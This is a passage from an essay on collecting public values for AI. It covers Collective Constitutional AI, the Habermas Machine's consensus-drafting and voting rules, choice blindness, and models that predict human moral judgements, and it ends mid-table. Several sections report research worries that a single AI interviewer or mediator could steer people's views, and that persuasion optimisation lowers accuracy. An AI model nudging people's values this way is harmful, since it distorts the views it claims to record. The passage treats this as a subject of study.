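Klingefjord and colleagues left the training of a model for later work. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, had already trained one in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used principles that members of the public had proposed. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The latest published round of Anthropic's AI-run interviews is *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026).

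| Exercise | Who took part | What it produced | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | A public list of principles and an experimental model trained on it | Anthropic added one principle to the list for a later model |
| OpenAI's public input | Over 1,000 people worldwide | A comparison of their views with the Model Spec, and a public dataset | OpenAI adopted some proposed changes and deferred or rejected others |
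| Anthropic's well-being study | 2,192 Claude users, of whom 624 answered again six months later | Correlations between how people use AI and how their lives are going | Anthropic began testing a feature that records how users want Claude to deal with them |

Collective Constitutional AI builds on a training method in which a language model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers kept the statements with wide support, merged duplicates and reworded the results as principles by hand. The resulting model matched one trained on Anthropic's own constitution in tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less social bias. But as *C3AI* (2025) points out, nobody had tested how closely such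 a model follows any single principle, so it is hard to say which of the public's ideas, if any, accounted for the difference.

Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the statements with wide support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for the second while disagreeing about everything it might require. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different worry, about a kind of rule by the majority. The lasting effect on Anthropic's products was one additional principle about respecting disability rights, according to the company's model card for Claude 3 (2024).

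OpenAI had people rank alternative replies to the same request, then compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposals and, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Those decisions may have been good, but OpenAI made them alone, even though it introduces the exercise by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

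Anthropic's well-being study surveyed people about their lives, not about how Claude ought to behave. Diario TI's *Anthropic* (2026) lists its limits: the participants were paid volunteers, there was no comparison group of people who do not use Claude, and users who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out before the second survey. Participants' average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 over six months, and the drop was three times as large among those aged 18 to 24. However, Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that changes in Claude use did not explain the decline.

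People who said they had lost a skill since taking up AI did not rate their capabilities any lower. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect many people now count what they can do with AI's help as part of what they can do. If so, people understood the same question differently, and anyone collecting knowledge by asking would miss this if they looked only at the average.

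In all three exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. This is a practical difficulty as well as a philosophical one, because only 15% of Americans in a separate Anthropic survey said they trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

### Whether people retrieve their answers or make them up

All these methods assume that people already have values to report. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt this, arguing that people often work out what they prefer when asked, and that how they are asked affects the answer.

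The classic evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1973), who offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose each bet about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the odds when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. If these gamblers had a settled preference between the bets, at least one of their two answers did not reflect it.

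Moral views might be firmer than preferences between bets. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When a participant turned the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the glue and came off, exposing new wording underneath. This reversed the meaning of two statements but left the participant's ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

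The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. In all, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Hall and Johansson call this failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

The experiment does not show that people have no moral views. Some participants may have read carelessly, trusted the paper over their memory, or felt awkward about objecting. Nearly a third caught both changes, and a person who can argue for surveillance may still oppose it. But the result does make people's approval of a written account of their views weaker evidence that the account is accurate. In moral graph elicitation, GPT-4 writes the card and the participant approves it. The researchers could run the Swedish test on this method by changing a line on some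 of the cards and counting how many people notice.

A defender of interviews can reply that a good one helps people put into words what they already grasp. Someone searching for the right word may reject four suggestions before accepting the fifth, which is hard to explain unless they already had some sense of what they meant. ZDNet Korea reports that many people who told Anthropic's interviewer they wanted to be more productive said, when it asked why, that they wanted more time with their children or to read a book after work. A poll would have recorded only their first answer.

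This reply is persuasive when the interviewer asks about something that has already happened, such as the Colombian office worker's Tuesday evening, because the interviewer could not have created it. Klingefjord and colleagues ask about choices people have actually made for a similar reason. They argue that only someone who regularly lives by a value knows what it leads them to notice, which makes the answer harder to fake. The reply is weaker when the interviewer asks which of two values is wiser, because many participants will never have compared them before.

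Klingefjord and colleagues use a definition of values from Taylor, who argued in his 1977 essay "What Is Human Agency?" that putting a vague sense of what matters into words partly changes that sense, though some ways of putting it are truer than others. If he is right, a chatbot interviewer helps shape the values it records. Participants in the moral graph study said they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them, which we would expect whether the chatbot had uncovered their values or helped form them. Interviewing the same people a few weeks later with a different model would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

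The interviewer's influence matters more when there is only one interviewer. A thousand human interviewers have different habits, so their biases may partly cancel out. If one model conducts every conversation, a slight tendency to steer people towards, say, personal autonomy will push all the answers in the same direction, and interviewing more people will not remove this bias. An Anthropic study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude suggests the worry is real. The Decoder reports that the researchers looked for exchanges that could impair people's ability to make their own value judgements. In one example, somebody asks whether their partner is being manipulative, and Claude could distort their view by agreeing. An interviewer gives less advice than that, but it still chooses which remarks to follow up.

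### The cache that kept deleted data

Even when people's answers are really their own, they may leave out a fact they know because they don't realize it matters. In Gogoll's software example, a developer knows that a cache, a temporary store that makes a program run faster, keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask the company to delete it. The developer sees this as a reasonable trade-off between speed and the cost of storage, but a user who was promised deletion may see it as a breach of privacy.

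Gogoll identifies three things that keep such a fact from influencing a decision. First, the knowledge is dispersed, since the developer knows how the cache behaves while somebody else knows who the users are and what the company has promised them. Second, engineers fail to see the fact as a moral matter, because they learn to describe their work in terms of speed, reliability and cost, and that description seems complete. Third, colleagues may discount what the developer says, because they trust engineers about code but privacy seems to be outside an engineer's field.

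The usual remedy is to tell staff to report anything with ethical implications. Gogoll objects that the developer could report the cache only if they already knew it raised an ethical issue, which is the knowledge the instruction is meant to collect. Even a senior engineer who knows how the cache works and that vulnerable people use the product may never connect the two, because years of practice have made it natural to think of caches as a matter of performance.

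An AI interviewer could do a lot to collect dispersed knowledge. It could talk to every developer in a company each week, which no ethics officer could do, and compare their answers with the privacy policy. It would still have to sort through a lot of detail, most of it harmless, and some of what developers know about their code is tacit. But a developer could easily give the 72-hour figure if asked.

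It might also repair the failure of interpretation, which I find the more interesting possibility, since an open survey cannot.

An AI interviewer could ask developers what happens to a user's data after the user deletes it, instead of asking them to report ethical problems. The developers could answer without seeing any moral significance in the question. This works only if the interviewer, or whoever wrote its instructions, already suspects that the software may not delete data as promised. A model that has learned about caches mainly from engineers' writing may, like the developers, treat them as a matter of performance and overlook that they can keep copies of deleted data. The interviewer would be little better placed than the developers to notice problems that nobody has yet recognised.

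Discounted testimony is harder to fix because the listener is at fault. Gogoll argues that ethics training, review boards and reporting channels each tend to fail on their own because each deals with at most one of the three mechanisms. If, hypothetically, a relevant fact had an independent 50% chance of getting past each mechanism, one such fact in eight would influence the decision. If an AI interviewer raised the chance to 90% for both dispersal and interpretation, about 40% would influence it, and most of the remaining loss would come from managers who heard the fact and ignored it.

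An AI interviewer could help a little by passing on the developer's own words along with the clause of the privacy policy that the cache seems to break. A manager would find that harder to dismiss than a remark in a meeting. But if the interviewer summarizes what several hundred employees said, the developer's remark may reach the manager as "some concerns about data retention", without the developer's name or any mention of 72 hours.

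## AI systems that search for statements a group can accept

An AI interviewer can collect what hundreds of people know, but someone else may still have to decide what to keep. Some researchers have tried to replace that decision with aggregation, which combines many people's views into one collective result by a stated rule. Their systems search for a consensus statement, a text written and selected so that as many group members as possible will accept it.

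The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argued that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK.

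### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, who never speak to each other. Each member spends five minutes writing a private paragraph that gives their view, and their reasons for it, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.

Another model, the personalised reward model, then predicts how each person would rank the drafts. It gives every draft x a score r(x) for each person, and the researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings so that

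probability that the person prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

matched the choices people had made. If one draft scores a point higher than another, the model puts the chance that the person prefers it at about 73%. Sorting the drafts by score gives the person's predicted ranking.

The system combines the five predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs, and keeps the winner. It does this four times, and the participants rank the four winners themselves. The system uses the same method to pick one of the four, and each person writes a private critique of it. The system then drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the chosen statement, and the participants rank the revisions. Finally, they choose between the original statement and the winning revision. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

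The system considers 64 drafts, in four batches of 16, but participants read only four of them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences instead of asking for them directly. This saves a lot of time, but the system can drop a draft because a model predicted that people would dislike it.

### What the experiments found

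To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and the promise of a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at conveying the majority's view, but not significantly better at including the minority's.

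The system's speed may matter more than its 56% result, because it wrote a statement in seconds while the human mediators needed several minutes. The researchers collected their data in 2023, with models much weaker than today's. A newer system might do better, but this isn't guaranteed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that had only been given instructions, did worse than the smaller model they had trained for the task.

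The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that took account of their critiques higher.

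Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split 80–20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But agreement did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

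Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine pleases the majority and ignores everyone else. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree" and measured where each opinion and group statement fell along it. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Even so, opinion shifted towards the majority more often than away from it, with the initial majority growing in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

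Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that this influence is only an average, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. A further difficulty for the moral knowledge problem is that the line measures which side of a question a text is on, not whether the text includes what people in the minority knew.

### A fact that loses the vote

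Suppose five residents discuss whether the council should close Mill Lane to cars, and the machine drafts three statements.

- A: Close the lane all day.
- B: Close it during the school run.
- C: Leave it open, because the minibus that takes disabled residents to their day centre has no other route.

Only the fifth resident, who drives the minibus at that time of day, knows about the route. The machine correctly predicts from the written opinions that two residents would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them B, A, C, and the driver would rank them C, B, A.

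The Schulze method begins by comparing the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft wins. Here B beats A by three votes to two and C by four to one, so B wins, which means the minibus cannot get through in the morning.

The vote worked as intended, because most of the residents do prefer B to each alternative. But they formed their preferences without knowing about the minibus. The machine predicts the rankings from paragraphs that people wrote before they heard from anyone else, so it can drop C before the other four can read it and change their minds. When a group accepts a statement, this shows that the statement suits what the members already believe, but they may not know the fact that matters most to their decision.

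The critique stage gives the driver another chance, because he can object that B would strand his passengers and the machine can then draft a version that exempts the minibus. The other residents would probably accept that version once they read it. This is an advantage over an ordinary vote, but it still depends on the driver realizing that the fact matters and on the new draft winning another predicted election. The model predicts the other residents' rankings from their opinions and critiques, none of which mentions a minibus.

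### When people misreport their views

The two residents who want an all-day closure could also get a better result by lying. They could write that they would rather leave the lane open than close it part-time, because drivers would ignore the signs. If the model predicts their ranking from these statements, it will predict that they rank the drafts A, C, B.

| Comparison | Honest opinions | After two residents misreport |
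|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 4–1 | A wins 4–1 |
| B against C | B wins 4–1 | C wins 3–2 |

Now B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, so no draft beats both of the others. The Schulze method then also counts indirect victories, which are chains of wins from one draft to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, measured by the number of votes for the winning side. A's chain to B runs through C, with wins of four votes and three, so its strength is 3. B beats A directly, also with three votes, so A and B tie. C drops out because A beats it with four votes, while C's chain back to A through B has a strength of only 3. If a coin toss settles the tie, the two residents get the all-day closure half the time, although they would never have got it by voting honestly.

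The two residents who prefer B could retaliate by claiming that they would rather leave the lane open than close it all day. C would then beat both A and B by three votes to two. The minibus would keep its route, but only by accident, as C would win even though four of the five residents actually rank it last.

Another voting rule would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no rule for choosing a single winner from people's rankings is safe from this kind of lying, provided that at least three options can win and no one voter always decides. There will always be some situation in which one person does better by misreporting. (In the Mill Lane example it took two.)

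Leonid Hurwicz, an economist whose work grew partly out of the socialist calculation debate, had raised the same question about economic planning. A planner who asks factory managers what they can produce should expect low figures if high ones lead to higher targets. Hurwicz looked for incentive-compatible rules, under which people do best by telling the truth. In 1972 he showed that even in a simple economy where people only trade goods, no incentive-compatible rule can guarantee an efficient result that leaves nobody worse off than before. His work adds a difficulty to the first of the four obstacles, because people with dispersed knowledge may have reasons to misreport it.

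*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a longer assessment of the Habermas Machine by several of its designers, acknowledges that the machine assumes people are sincere. The designers chose to count rankings partly because adding up how strongly people felt would reward exaggeration. The machine's complexity also makes it hard to manipulate, since the two residents would have to guess what it would draft and how the model would interpret their opinions. But people might learn to do this after using it several times. The participants in the experiments had little reason to try, because nothing they cared about depended on the result.

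### Fairness and size

The same assessment looks at fairness in each part of the system. The drafts may not cover the full range of opinion, and the voting rule can only choose among those drafts. The reward model may also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', particularly if they write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. If the model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person in effect casts the wrong vote without knowing it. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, and having the system ask a question when a prediction is uncertain.

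Someone also has to choose the rule for combining preferences. Suppose five people score one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another draft 6 each. Adding up the scores favours the first draft by 37 to 30. Ranking the drafts by their lowest score favours the second. An earlier version of the system could use either rule. Each rule reflects a different view of what people owe to those who disagree with them, so whoever sets up the system has to take a position on a moral question before anyone writes anything.

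The experiments involved groups of at most five people, and the designers would like to work with much larger ones. A model available in 2024 could take in about a thousand opinions at once. But they warn that a system seeking approval from very large groups may produce short, bland statements. For example, "Mill Lane should be safe for everyone" would offend nobody but wouldn't settle any disagreement. It would also be hard for a person to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions was accurate or included invented ones.

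Their main proposal for large groups is hierarchical aggregation. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the people at each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check.

A weakness of the proposal, as with electoral districts, is that the result can depend on how people are grouped. If the majority prevailed completely at each stage, 216 of 1,000 people could decide the outcome (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). The actual machine gives minorities some influence, so the effect should be smaller. A little-known fact could still be lost, because if a table's statement leaves it out, the later stages work from a text that doesn't contain it.

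The designers also did not have the machine assess the substance of people's opinions. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), it does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If the minibus driver was mistaken and there was another way to the day centre, the machine would not correct him. It can therefore help a group agree on something false. Tessler and colleagues discuss adding an AI expert that could answer questions, or notes in which participants check each other's claims. They describe the risk as "cooking the books", because whoever decides which information is trustworthy can steer the outcome. On contested questions, having somebody decide which facts are correct gives power back to a central body.

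### Maps, vetoes and slates

Polis, the voting website that Anthropic used to collect principles from the public, groups people who vote in similar ways and shows what each group thinks, rather than looking for a single winning statement. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes a different system, describes this as surfacing "the geometry of disagreement". Polis also highlights statements that have high approval in every group. A simple way to score these would be to multiply the groups' approval rates. A statement with 80% approval in one group and 70% in another would score 0.56, while one with 95% and 20% would score 0.19, although the averages of the two rates, 75% and 57.5%, are closer together.

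On Polis, the driver's statement about the minibus could stay visible even if most people voted against it, and this would not depend on a machine predicting that others would like it. But if thousands of people submitted statements, readers would need a way to find his, and a ranking by approval would put it near the bottom.

Chooi and colleagues propose still searching for one statement but giving minorities a veto. They object that the Schulze method follows the majority too closely. Suppose a machine drafts 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The Schulze method treats the 99 as a single candidate, so if a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins. Under the alternative rule, the proportional veto core, a group that makes up a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the possible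 statements to it. For a group of 30%, that means more than 70% of the statements. Even a small minority could therefore block the insult, because its members would prefer the 99 neutral statements.

In an experiment with statements and preferences generated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Language models instructed to write common-ground statements usually avoided this problem, though models that the researchers had not adapted to the population did worse.

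A veto is meant to protect minorities by letting them block statements they strongly dislike, but it would not help the driver. In the Mill Lane example, the two residents who favour an all-day closure are 40% of the group, so they can block a draft if they both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. Both rank the other two drafts above C, so they can block C by themselves, even though it is the only draft that mentions the minibus. The driver is 20% of the group and would have to prefer more than 80% of the drafts to the one he wanted to block, which is impossible with three drafts. If there were many more drafts, he could block roughly the fifth of them that he liked least, but he still could not get the fact about the minibus into the winning draft.

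In *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues (2023) instead use a language model to produce a slate of several statements, so that people with different views can each have one that represents them. They also prove that the slate will be representative in the following sense. Suppose n people are to have a slate of k statements. The people can be divided among the statements, as equally as possible, so that no group of n/k or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rating their assigned statement below that level.

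With 100 people and five statements, for example, no group of 20 or more could make that complaint. The guarantee covers every statement anyone might write, not only those the model produced. It holds only if the model correctly estimates people's ratings and finds the best statement for a given group, which real models can do only approximately. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 out of 100 people said a slate of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

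The driver could be left out here too. A slate of two statements guarantees a statement only to groups of at least 2.5 people, so in practice three, and he is one person. He would be guaranteed a statement only if the slate had five. If one resident in a thousand knew about the minibus, the guarantee would require a thousand statements, and the council would again have to read everybody's opinion.

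Like the veto, the guarantee gives people influence according to their numbers. This is reasonable for interests but does not suit knowledge, because the importance of a fact does not depend on how many people know it. Hayek's shipper was useful because he knew about an empty hold that almost nobody else knew about. The moral graph is meant to avoid this problem by following judgements about who is wiser, but it depends on people recognising wisdom.

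### The objection to aiming at consensus

Some critics think the Habermas Machine should not be designed to produce agreement. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, rather than as something deliberation should be organised to produce. People can hardly argue in good faith unless they already agree, for example, that reasons count and that anyone affected may speak.

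On this view, agreement is valuable when people reach it by finding each other's reasons convincing. A system that aims directly at agreement may produce it in some other way, such as by choosing vaguer words. Similarly, if a school teaches only what is on the exam, its pupils' marks are no longer a good measure of what they know.

The designers' best reply is that they use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if their opinions differ. These can include a description of what people disagree about. The machine could write that the residents agree about keeping children safe, disagree about closing the lane, and need to find out about the minibus. People might also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. The statements are only proposals, which the participants can criticise, revise or reject.

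This reply shows that the machine can produce statements Volpe might welcome. It is less convincing about what the machine will tend to produce, because the researchers trained it to win endorsement. If people prefer a smooth compromise to an honest account of their disagreement, the machine will learn to write the compromise. The researchers could partly test this by counting how many of the final statements from groups that remained divided said so.

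Zaghouani proposes changing the target. The system would choose the statement with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure,

where coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out critiques that people have flagged as important. For each such critique, the penalty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest clause in the statement, multiplied by the importance of the critique. Suppose the driver's critique has an importance of 1, and its similarity to the closest clause is 0.3 in statement B and 0.9 in a version with an exception for the minibus. The penalty would fall from 0.7 to 0.1. This is a plan for others to test, and it needs somebody to flag the critique and choose the four weights. But it would at least let a fact count for something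 before most of the group had accepted it.

Others object to removing conversation. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other. He thinks friction between people helps them understand the values behind a disagreement. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the design gives humans a secondary role. The designers accept that private, typed exchanges lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. They reply that people may be more candid in private, and report that many participants felt they had learned about other viewpoints.

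Losing conversation matters most for tacit knowledge. The driver could type a sentence about his route, but the night nurse could not put what she heard in her patient's voice into a written opinion, and the other participants could not ask her about it.

### Learning or influence

People's views moved closer together after they used the Habermas Machine, perhaps because they had learned from each other or because a well-written text had influenced them. Groups that simply read each other's opinions did not converge. They had access to the same sort of information, since the machine makes its statements out of participants' own opinions. This suggests that new information was not enough to cause the convergence.

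It does not rule out learning, however. One clear statement may be easier to absorb than separate paragraphs, and people can learn from each other without agreeing more. Those groups also wrote no critiques, and writing a critique may make people think harder about a question.

The convergence also did not depend on anything peculiar to AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups converged to a similar extent in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. But human mediators can influence people too, and AI systems are now very good at it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

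Persuasion can teach people something if the arguments are sound. But an earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found in experiments with nearly 77,000 people that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make what they wrote less accurate. Unlike those models, the Habermas Machine was trained to write statements that people endorse, not to win arguments, but it could still get endorsements by changing readers' minds.

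Tessler and colleagues checked for this kind of influence by testing whether groups tended to move towards the majority when more of the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship. They ran a similar test in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, to see whether groups moved towards "agree" when the statements leaned towards it. That relationship was not significant either, but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Both tests measured which side the statements favoured, so they would not detect influence through the choice of examples or through a tone that made one concern sound more reasonable than another.

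In the assembly, separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and agreement that the UK should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, so the changes did not all favour one political side. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

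If separate groups arrive at the same view, they may have found the same good reasons. But the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, so any new information had to come from the participants or the machine. The same machine also mediated every group, so they were all exposed to any bias it had, as people questioned by a single AI interviewer would be. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of good reasons than it would be with different mediators.

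The participants' own reports do not settle the matter. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of rounds and had not changed in about 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written. They may have found a better way to say what they already thought. But the Swedish participants who defended reversed answers to a survey also believed they were explaining their own views, so these reports could be mistaken.

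Psychologists have a more direct way to test whether a group shares what its members know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information among the members, so they had to pool it, most groups chose someone else, because they tended to talk about what they all already knew. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment with the Habermas Machine by giving one member of each group a fact like the minibus route, checking whether it appeared in the final statement, and asking the other members afterwards whether they knew it.

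## Learning morality from records of what people say and do

The night nurse could not type out what she heard in her patient's voice, but she may not need to. A system that learned from enough conversations like hers might learn to do what she does, even though nobody could state the rule she follows. A central body could then acquire the skill without a report, so it would matter much less that people cannot put their tacit knowledge into one.

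### From driving to the bedside

Driving is the best example for this reply. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts Polanyi's view that "a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar" could not replace a driver's skill. He was right about the theory, but self-driving cars now work well.

An early system shows how this is possible. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van. A camera filmed the road while a person drove. For each picture, the network produced a steering angle, and a training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers to bring that angle closer to the driver's. After a few minutes, the network could follow similar roads by itself. Nobody had written a rule about kerbs or bends, and the driver did not have to know which parts of the view mattered.

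Language models learn from text in much the same way. The model predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts it when it is wrong. Novels, court judgments and advice columns show people using a great deal of moral skill, and to predict how a character will react to a lie, the model needs some way of tracking how people react to lies. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

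Festré and Østbye (2024), in *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy*, point out that Polanyi described tacit knowledge as a process in which a committed person, in a particular social setting, combines clues into a whole, as we see a face without attending to each feature. He did not regard it as something one person could hand to another. On this view, a network that copies a driver's steering has not acquired the driver's knowledge. That may be true, but the argument against central bodies was that they would decide badly, so if a system judged cases as well as the nurse does, it would not matter for that argument whether the system had knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

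The Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists, has a different reason for doubt. It argues that driving involves physical space and a narrow range of actions, whereas understanding a person requires interpreting what they do. It also says that AI excels at chess but does poorly in complicated social games, though AI's success against champion debaters casts doubt on that claim.

A more lasting difference is that moral mistakes are harder to identify than driving mistakes. When a car takes a bend badly, it leaves the road, and everyone agrees that it has failed. If the nurse tells a patient too much, he may just go quiet, and two experienced colleagues might disagree about whether she was wrong. For most moral judgements, the only evidence of success in the records is someone else's assessment.

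A model that learns from such records might therefore predict people's verdicts, give reasons that people find good, or judge correctly. A model trained on the newspapers of a slave-owning town could predict what the townspeople would think about returning a runaway and write a defence of it that they admired, but it would still be wrong about whether the runaway should be returned.

### Predicting what people will choose

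The most ambitious attempt at prediction is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text transcripts, each containing the instructions and every choice one participant made. The transcripts cover 60,092 people and over 10 million choices. The researchers then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and added new adjustable numbers, 0.15% as many as the model already had. They trained these to predict only the participants' choices in the transcripts.

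They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Their measure was the average of

−ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. Converted back into probabilities (as geometric means), these scores are about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur also did well on experiments that were absent from its training data. In one, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of a familiar task, and another concerned moral decisions.

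Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on understanding the task. For the four tasks on which it predicted people best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the letters participants had pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the letters. It did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of the information there.

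The order to press J is a weak test, because the rest of the transcript shows the participant pressing other keys, and a good predictor should use that evidence. The result with only the letters is harder to dismiss. Liu and Ding suspect that Centaur relies on statistical patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. People do have such habits, so using them is a legitimate way to predict. But a model that predicts the nurse will tell the next patient the truth because she told the last five has not learned what she notices in a patient, so it would be wrong about the patient for whom she makes an exception.

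Other critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person at all. According to an article in Science (2025), they complain that it can recall more digits and react faster than people can. Musslick (2025) accepts that Centaur is a significant step towards predicting behaviour but does not consider it a reliable substitute for human participants.

### Moral verdicts and small changes of wording

Researchers were training programs on moral verdicts long before Centaur. To train MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics, an ethicist scored possible responses to each case on four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then derived a rule that fitted her answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

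Delphi, a model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million examples of ordinary people's moral judgements. It could distinguish killing a bear from killing a bear to save your child. Users soon found that it gave prejudiced answers, and its developers later recommended combining such models with explicit moral theories.

General-purpose models soon became good at the same task. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too familiar to the models. They changed the meaning of 30 scenarios by altering only a few letters or words in each. People and several models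 then rated both versions, using negative numbers for immoral acts. The ratings below come from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Original and reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
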